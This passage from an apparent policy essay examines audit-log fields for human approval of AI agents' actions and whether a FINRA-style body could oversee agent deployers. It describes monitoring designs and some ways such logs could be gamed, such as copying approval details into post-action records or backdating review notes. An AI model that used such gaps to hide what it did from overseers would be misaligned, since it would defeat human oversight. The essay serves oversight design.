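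If a regulator punished every "none," firms would enter false reviews. Most of an agent's actions, such as looking up a supplier's address, don't need a supervisor, and firms should be able to record "none" for them openly. An examiner can then count how often "none" appears next to large payments, which is much easier than detecting invented reviews.

### What existing texts require

Article 12(3) of the EU's AI Act is the most specific legal rule on identifying people in AI logs. For remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a watch list, the log must identify the people who verified the results. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

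The required log would name officers A and B, but it would not have to show when each of them checked the match, what they saw or whether they agreed. If B checked the match an hour after the police stopped the passenger, the log could omit that and still satisfy Article 12(3).

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a more general rule in its AI Security Verification Standard. Kainan and Hershman quote requirement 12.4.2, which covers "security-critical proactive actions" and specifies "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". A record of Mensah's approval would meet it with her name, the time 10:03:20, the $48,000 and the word "approved". The record could omit the $58,000, because the values don't have to be recorded again after the action.

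The signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose for code changes documents the agent's actions well, because its session logs include tool calls and their arguments. The record must name an "owner", but "reviewers" are usually optional, and in their example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The format includes times for the whole process but not for the review. It can list, by digest, the guidelines the agent received, so that an examiner can check whether the agent had the right context. It has no similar list of the documents the reviewer saw, although the same method would work for them.

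*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which carries no IETF endorsement. The format requires every record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, a record must exist before any money moves. The format has separate fields for a person overriding the agent and for the agent referring a decision to a person, but none for an ordinary approval. When the agent refers a decision, the log can optionally include a digest of the material it sent to the person, which is the closest any of these texts comes to recording what the supervisor saw.

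| Question | AI Act, Article 12(3) | OWASP 12.4.2 | Kainan and Hershman | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Time of use, database searched and matching input | Action parameters | Full tool calls, in linked logs | Tool name and a digest of the parameters |
| Under whose authority? | No | Approver's name | Owner's name | Optional reference to a policy |
| Who could stop it? | No | No | No | Only who received a referral |
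| What did that person see? | No | No | No | Optional digest, for referrals only |
| When did she decide? | No | One timestamp | No | Only for overrides and referrals |
| What did she decide? | No | Yes | No, only how the process ended | Only for overrides |
| Did the action match? | No | No | Partly, because a digest identifies the exact code | Partly, through linked records |

A programmer could follow one of Sharif's rules in a way that hides the change in Mensah's payment. The rule requires the records before and after an action to contain the same details, or a reference that links them. If the programmer copies the details from the first record into the second, the log will show $48,000 twice, whatever the bank sent. To prevent this, the second record has to come from the payment system.

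The draft is also unreliable on other rules. It says the AI Act's logging duties take effect in August 2026, although the EU has deferred them, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging, as one on the life cycle of AI systems. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, but he could not read the text. Its title and stage don't show whether it covers human approvals, so a field-by-field comparison will have to wait for publication.

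The AIMS draft on agent identity, which an IETF working group is developing, has more institutional support. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors include employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. According to a summary by API Evangelist, the required audit fields include the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier for linking records. Zhao adds that the log must include the action requested but need not include values such as the recipient. A log with only these minimum fields could show that the agent had permission to make a payment from the firm's account but omit both the $48,000 and the $58,000. Zhao also notes that the draft says further work may be needed on how agents ask users for approval during a task.

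Another draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), proposes a package of records that a firm could give an outside regulator, and a separate mechanism for referring decisions to people. The draft *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's conversations. An IETF draft on audit architecture would have every system involved in a task write its own record and pass on the information needed to link the records. This would work well for Mensah's payment, because an examiner can find the mismatch only by comparing records from two systems.

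### Which actions need a full record

Recording every field for every action would be wasteful. Shi and DiFranzo suggest concentrating human attention on actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the user. The records can follow the same principle:

- For a lookup that changes nothing, a short record is enough. It needs the tool, the target, the time, an identifier and the type of supervision, which will usually be "none".
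- For a small or reversible change, the log should add the permission and the values before and after execution. A standing permission with later sampling is usually sufficient.
- For a large payment, a message to an outsider or a permanent deletion, the log should contain every field that applies, and a person should normally approve the action first.

Even lookups that are harmless on their own need a short record, because harm can come from a sequence of actions. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then email a summary to a competitor. Only the email is irreversible, but without a record of the lookup, an examiner may not be able to tell where the information came from.

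Storage is cheap enough that its cost shouldn't determine what a firm logs. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's agents make a million tool calls a day, that 10,000 of them need a full record, and that a short record takes 1 kilobyte. Sharif advises keeping each record below 64 kilobytes, so assume that a full record takes 64 kilobytes, plus 500 kilobytes for a copy of what the approver saw.

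short records: 990,000 × 1 KB ≈ 1 GB a day

full records: 10,000 × 564 KB ≈ 5.6 GB a day

The total is about 6.6 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes over three years. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, three years of records would cost about $145 a month. Keeping a full record of all million calls would cost about $12,000 a month.

People's time costs far more. Spending one minute reviewing each of the 10,000 actions would take 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time employees, and cost about $6,700 at $40 an hour. If the firm instead required individual approval only for the 500 riskiest actions and covered the rest with standing permissions, one employee could review those 500 in a little over eight hours. A firm that wants to save money should therefore reduce the number of approvals before it removes fields from the log.

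### How long to keep the records, and in what form

Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Neither period is long enough for many payments. The firm's auditors might first question a January 2026 payment to the supplier in March 2027, fourteen months later. A simple rule would be to keep the approval record for as long as the firm has to keep the invoice, and delete most short records after six months unless an investigation has begun.

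The records can expose sensitive information, such as bank details and customers' names. To avoid this, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores digests instead. For Mensah's payment, the two digests would differ, so an examiner would know that something had changed but not what. The examiner would have to get the original values from another system, if the firm still had them.

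It makes more sense to decide field by field whether to log the value itself or only a digest. The amount, the currency and the supplier's reference are not very sensitive inside a payment log, and an examiner needs to read them. A digest is enough for the supplier's bank account number, because the examiner only needs to know whether it stayed the same. To stop anyone from guessing the number, the firm can add a secret value before hashing, as described earlier. It must use the same secret for the approval and the payment, or identical account numbers would give different digests.

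Privacy law sometimes gives people the right to have their data erased. Sharif proposes replacing an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and digest but not its content, so the rest of the hash chain can still pass verification. Kainan and Hershman similarly point out that a signed statement can survive after the firm has deleted the logs cited in the statement.

An examiner can't tell from a tombstone what Mensah saw, and a firm could delete an embarrassing record and leave only a tombstone. The tombstone should therefore record who ordered the deletion and the legal reason for it. A firm already under investigation should need the regulator's consent before deleting a record.

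### Will more fields mean more box-ticking?

People who are constantly asked for approval tend to click without thinking, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that their consent is then only superficial. On this view, an eleven-field record would encourage firms to produce detailed paperwork for reviews that nobody carried out.

A log can have more fields without requiring more clicks. When Mensah approves a payment, she supplies only her decision, and software fills in the other fields. But if a form made her type a reason each time, she would soon be pasting in "checked and approved", much as doctors at teaching hospitals used a template to state that they had examined the patient.

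The more serious danger is that firms respond to a logging rule by asking for more approvals, since a log full of approvals makes an agent look well supervised. A regulator can discourage this by accepting standing permissions for routine work and not treating the number of approvals as a measure of quality. Zhao also prefers that people approve a defined batch of actions rather than confirm each one, partly because constant confirmation may make them rely too heavily on the agent.

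For the largest payments, the approval screen could require Mensah to enter the amount from the invoice before it shows the agent's figure. She couldn't easily do this without opening the invoice or asking someone who had, and the log would contain her figure to compare with the agent's. This takes perhaps twenty seconds, so it suits a $48,000 payment better than an order of printer paper. It also tests only whether she found the amount, so she could pass by copying the total from a forged invoice.

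A complete record can make a careless review look careful, so the fields are better at ruling out supervision than at proving it. They can show that the approver had no power to stop the action, saw the wrong document, decided too late or approved a different amount. If none of these faults appears, the examiner still needs tests with planted errors to find out whether the approver usually catches them.

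A regulator should also be willing to remove fields. After two years, it could check which fields had ever changed an examiner's conclusion. If examiners had caught dozens of false reviews using the list of opened documents, but the time the screen appeared had never mattered, firms could stop recording the time and keep the list.

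## Could a self-regulatory body see as much of AI agents as of trading?

FINRA can demand a broker's records because every US brokerage firm has to join it. AI companies don't have to join any comparable body. Several 2026 proposals would create a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, but they focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. People who approve an agent's payments, like Mensah, usually work for a company that uses the agent, not one that develops such models.

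### The proposals and what became of them

In April, Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that developers neglect safety because cautious companies lose customers to less cautious ones. Rules that bound all of them would remove that disadvantage. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modeled partly on FINRA and state bar associations. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that such a body could set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits".

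Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*, his proposed body would develop tests for advanced models, and the tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Days later the press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) adds that nobody had yet explained what that body would assess or who would pay for it.

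These plans include little about access to records. Google's body would review companies' procedures and oversee audits before a model's release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Hassabis's would have technical experts review the models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, called enforcement the "least developed component" of the proposals because they didn't explain who would check that developers complied. In his own design, enforcement staff would audit how a developer chooses its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. That implies a right to see internal records, but Thomas doesn't list the records a developer would have to keep.

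Membership in Thomas's design starts at models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models pass. Deployers have a small role. For example, a company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. Mensah's employer, a manufacturer, would not be a member, and the body would have no right to find out whether she opened the invoice.

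As of early December 2026, none of these bodies exists. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had told President Trump that the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Trump did not agree to it.

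On 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord leaves the policing to the companies and has no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would require some record of what agents do, but only at the six companies.

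A government task force led by Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, also has 120 days from its creation in October to report on AI risks and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Congress may act too, since Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one Democrat is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced models, to require more incident reports and audits from developers.

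Two other bills are more relevant to Mensah's employer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one that would have NIST write standards for organisations' secure use of agents, and another that would make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents. Liability could give a company its own reason to keep good logs, since it might need them in court, but it could also give the company a reason to keep none.

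Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter for AI companies would rely on executives certifying their compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jeffrey Stephan's foreclosure affidavits showed that sworn statements can be unreliable, so the certificates would need other records to support them.

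### Seven conditions that make trading visible

Regulators can reconstruct trading because of several features of securities markets, some of which long predate the CAT. AI agents share only a few of these features.

| Condition | Trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unit of action | Yes | Possible for payments, code releases and a few other actions, but not in general |
| Someone else records the same event | Usually | Yes for actions that reach another company, no for internal ones |
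| Few points through which activity passes | Yes | Partly, because a few providers handle requests to hosted models |
| Stable identities | Mostly | Possible for companies and supervisors, difficult for agents |
| Compulsory membership | Yes | Not today. Practical for developers, but not for every deployer |
| Known patterns of misconduct | Many | Few, though more for careless supervision |
| Legal duty to report | Yes | Not for routine actions, but Congress could create one |

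An order to buy 100 shares of XYZ means the same thing at every broker. Tool calls also have a standard form, but a call that runs a shell command might list some files or erase a database. One call can start a program that sends a thousand emails, and a single payment might take six calls, so counting calls reveals little about what an agent did. A regulator would do better to define a short list of consequential actions and require the same fields for each, whichever tools the agent used.

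The value of a second record depends on who has to report it. Brokers and exchanges must both report to the CAT, but a self-regulatory body for AI could not make a bank report an agent's payment to a supplier. For internal actions, such as deleting a customer's file, there may be no outside record.

According to Thomas, FINRA's rules reach at least one side of nearly every US securities transaction. Model providers are the nearest equivalent for agents, but they handle requests to the model rather than the actions that follow. They also never receive requests to an open-weight model running on a company's own computers.

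Even so, a body made up only of developers could help examiners check deployers' logs. It could require its members to keep a digest of every exchange with a customer's agent. An examiner who later obtained the customer's log could use the digests to check that no exchange was missing or altered, and members wouldn't have to store the text. The digests wouldn't show whether a payment went through or whether a person approved it.

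Companies are easier to identify than agents. An agent can run in fifty copies at once and get a new model overnight, but the company that deploys it and the employee who supervises it stay the same. Thomas suggests that safety officers at developers might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. Extending this to supervisors at deployers would let an examiner follow a careless supervisor from one employer to the next, as FINRA can with a registered broker, though it would make no sense to require a licence for approving minor purchases such as printer paper.

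Compulsory membership is probably the hardest condition to meet. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen developers to join his body. The United States has roughly six million companies with employees. If one in a hundred used agents for consequential work, a body for deployers would have 60,000 members, about 18 times as many as FINRA. With enough staff for 2,000 examinations a year, it would examine each member once every thirty years.

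Misconduct is also harder to recognise in agent logs than in trading records. Layering follows the same pattern whoever does it, so one program can search everybody's orders for it. Whether an agent should have deleted a file depends on what somebody like Reyes allowed, so a program can't judge the deletion without a record of what was allowed.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. If one in 100,000 agent actions is seriously harmful, 10 million actions will include 100 harmful ones. A program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Velocity's closed alerts are an example of what can happen to the others. Careless supervision is easier to search for, because an approval that comes after the payment looks much the same in any company.

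For supervision, the gap between trading and AI agents is smaller than it appears in the table. FINRA also has to examine firms' own files to learn about managers' reviews, and an AI body with a right to examine deployers could do the same. But it would lack a market-wide database like FINRA's for deciding which firms to examine.

### Three ways to hold the logs

Suppose a fraudster sends forged invoices to 40 companies, and in the same week each company's AI agent pays $9,000 into his account. At one of the companies, a haulage firm, a manager approved 300 payments in an hour. When an examiner asks about the payments, the firm writes review notes and backdates them to the week of the fraud.

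If deployers keep their own logs and produce them on request, the body learns of the fraud only if someone complains. It may then ask the haulage firm for its log and receive the invented notes along with the genuine entries. This design is inexpensive and private, but it works badly for a body that can rarely visit.

A daily digest held outside the firm would expose the invented notes, but it wouldn't help the body notice the fraud, because nobody can search a digest for a bank account.

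Under central reporting, a firm's software would send a short record of each payment above some threshold. The record would include the firm's identifier, a code for the receiving account, a range for the amount, the type of supervision and how long the approver took. If every firm coded accounts in the same way, as brokers do with customers for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a program could find, for example, 40 firms paying the same new account within days. It could also find firms that usually report no supervision for large payments.

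Storing these records would be easy. If 60,000 firms each reported 500 actions a day, at 300 bytes per record, the body would receive 30 million records, or 9 gigabytes, a day. The CAT receives about 26,000 times as many records. Accuracy is a bigger worry, because no second company would report the approval, and firms would soon learn which review times look suspicious. Banks might also spot the forged account first, since they can see the payments directly.

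The best arrangement is probably for deployers to keep the full logs, deposit digests every day, and report summaries only for actions where the same problem is likely to appear at many firms. Examiners could then choose which firms to visit partly from the summaries and partly at random, and check each summary against the full log. Without the random choices, they would never visit a firm that falsified its summaries well.

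### Who else could read them

Any log that a regulator can read may also attract litigants and thieves. A lawsuit can override a company's own deletion policy, as happened to OpenAI. The *New York Times* and other publishers had sued it for copyright infringement and wanted to search users' ChatGPT conversations for copies of their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves, which it normally erased within 30 days. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers whose contracts provided for no retention.

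OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people outside the lawsuit. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, and a sample without names is much less intrusive than everyone's full history. But the users could do little about the disclosure, and removing names doesn't reliably make free text anonymous. Someone who asks about a rare disease and a custody hearing in a small town may be easy to identify. Agent logs can be even more revealing, because an agent with access to a mailbox may copy passwords and doctors' letters into its log.

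A body that never collects this text can't leak it or hand it over in a lawsuit. Summaries and digests are therefore much safer to hold centrally than full logs. A law creating the body should also limit what others can obtain from it, as the FAA's rules do for airlines' flight data. Otherwise a supplier in a contract dispute might go to the body for records it couldn't easily get from the firm.

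An AI body would also need to protect trade secrets, because its members would compete with one another and an agent's log might contain source code or the price a company plans to bid. Thomas would have members lend employees to the committees that draft rules but would keep enforcement staff separate. That separation should also cover the logs, so that an employee on loan from one developer can't read the records of another developer's customers.

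Logs from lawyers' AI agents may be covered by legal privilege, which lets clients keep communications with their lawyers confidential. In the United States, someone who shows a privileged document to a government agency usually can't later withhold it from other opponents. Congress made an exception for documents that banks give to their regulators, and a law on agent logs would need a similar one. Until then, a law firm could reasonably show an examiner that a partner had reviewed an agent's draft before it went out, but withhold the draft itself.

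### The case against copying FINRA

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that self-regulation in finance gradually became government regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman said the government would keep its "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges took the lead. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after gaps in the exchanges' performance had become clear.

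The Cato Institute thinks the same would happen to an AI body, because the Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give to a private organisation. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, an appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body might be unlawful without close supervision, but that supervision might make it as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

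Thomas accepts that a government agency would have to approve the body's rules and hear appeals. He also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as industry funding and salaries near $1 million, but notes that it never has. His position and the Cato Institute's are closer on records than they look. The Cato Institute would let private bodies carry out audits, but orders compelling disclosure would either come from a federal agency or be subject to prompt agency review. A private body could therefore ask a deployer for its logs, and the agency could issue an order if the deployer refused.

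The Cato Institute would also replace the single body with several, each attached to an agency that knows its field, such as cybersecurity or biology. Specialists would understand the records better, but each body might see only part of a task in which an agent reads an email, changes some code and pays an invoice. American regulators had this problem with the separate audit trails that existed before the CAT. The Cato Institute suggests a central technical office to set common minimum standards, which could help if they included a shared identifier for each task.

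People across the political spectrum worry about large companies capturing their regulator. Bessent told a House committee that the large developers must not do so, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and expects developers to want their rivals inspected.

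His safeguards don't address a conflict of interest specific to agents. Developers sell agents to deployers, so when an agent causes harm, a body run by developers has a reason to blame the deployer's supervisor rather than the product, and the deployer has no vote in that body. If the body examined deployers at all, they would need seats on its board, or the supervising agency would have to decide cases in which developers and deployers blame each other.

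People who object to the CAT because it collects innocent investors' orders will object even more to a database of agents' actions. Much of their concern is justified, and excluding private individuals' agents would be sensible. For companies, the summaries could leave out employees' names and everything anyone wrote. They would still show the body how fast a firm's approvers work, and the firm could use the same figures to push its approvers to work faster.

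Compliance costs would burden small firms most. If complying costs a firm $6,000 a year regardless of its size, a bakery whose agent makes 600 payments a year pays $10 for each, and a retailer with 600,000 payments pays one cent. Thomas argues that compliance costs won't protect incumbents, because building an advanced model already costs billions, but this doesn't apply to a bakery. It would be better to require the companies that sell agent software to produce standard logs, because they can build the feature once for all their customers. The body could also exempt firms whose agents handle little money, provided it adds up each firm's payments across accounts so that none qualifies by splitting them.

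### Where comparable visibility is most plausible

Brokerage comes closest to allowing this, because FINRA already has compulsory membership, supervision rules and the right to inspect members' files, and agents' orders go into the CAT like any other orders. A marker for agent-generated orders, similar to CME's flag for automated trading, would let FINRA find those orders and ask the broker to identify who was supervising. FINRA could require the marker with the SEC's approval, without a new law or a new body.

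Payments also meet most of the conditions. Every payment has an amount, a payer and a recipient, and the banks at both ends keep records. Nacha, a private association, writes the rules for direct transfers between US bank accounts. It could add a code for payments that an agent initiated, and another for the type of approval. The banks would have to trust their customers to fill in the codes correctly, so someone would have to check a sample of payments against the customers' logs.

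Code deployment is technically well suited to audit trails, but the legal conditions are poor. Each change has a unique identifier, and the company that hosts the code is usually not the one that wrote it. Programmers, however, have no equivalent of FINRA. Large customers could partly fill this gap with contracts that require evidence of human review. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that follow the self-regulatory body's standards. It could set a similar condition for suppliers whose agents write software.

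General office work is the least promising area for this kind of oversight. When an agent researches competitors and drafts a pricing plan that an executive adopts, no other company records the work, and no standard reporting field describes what the agent did. An examiner would have only the firm's own log and the executive's account of how carefully she read the draft.
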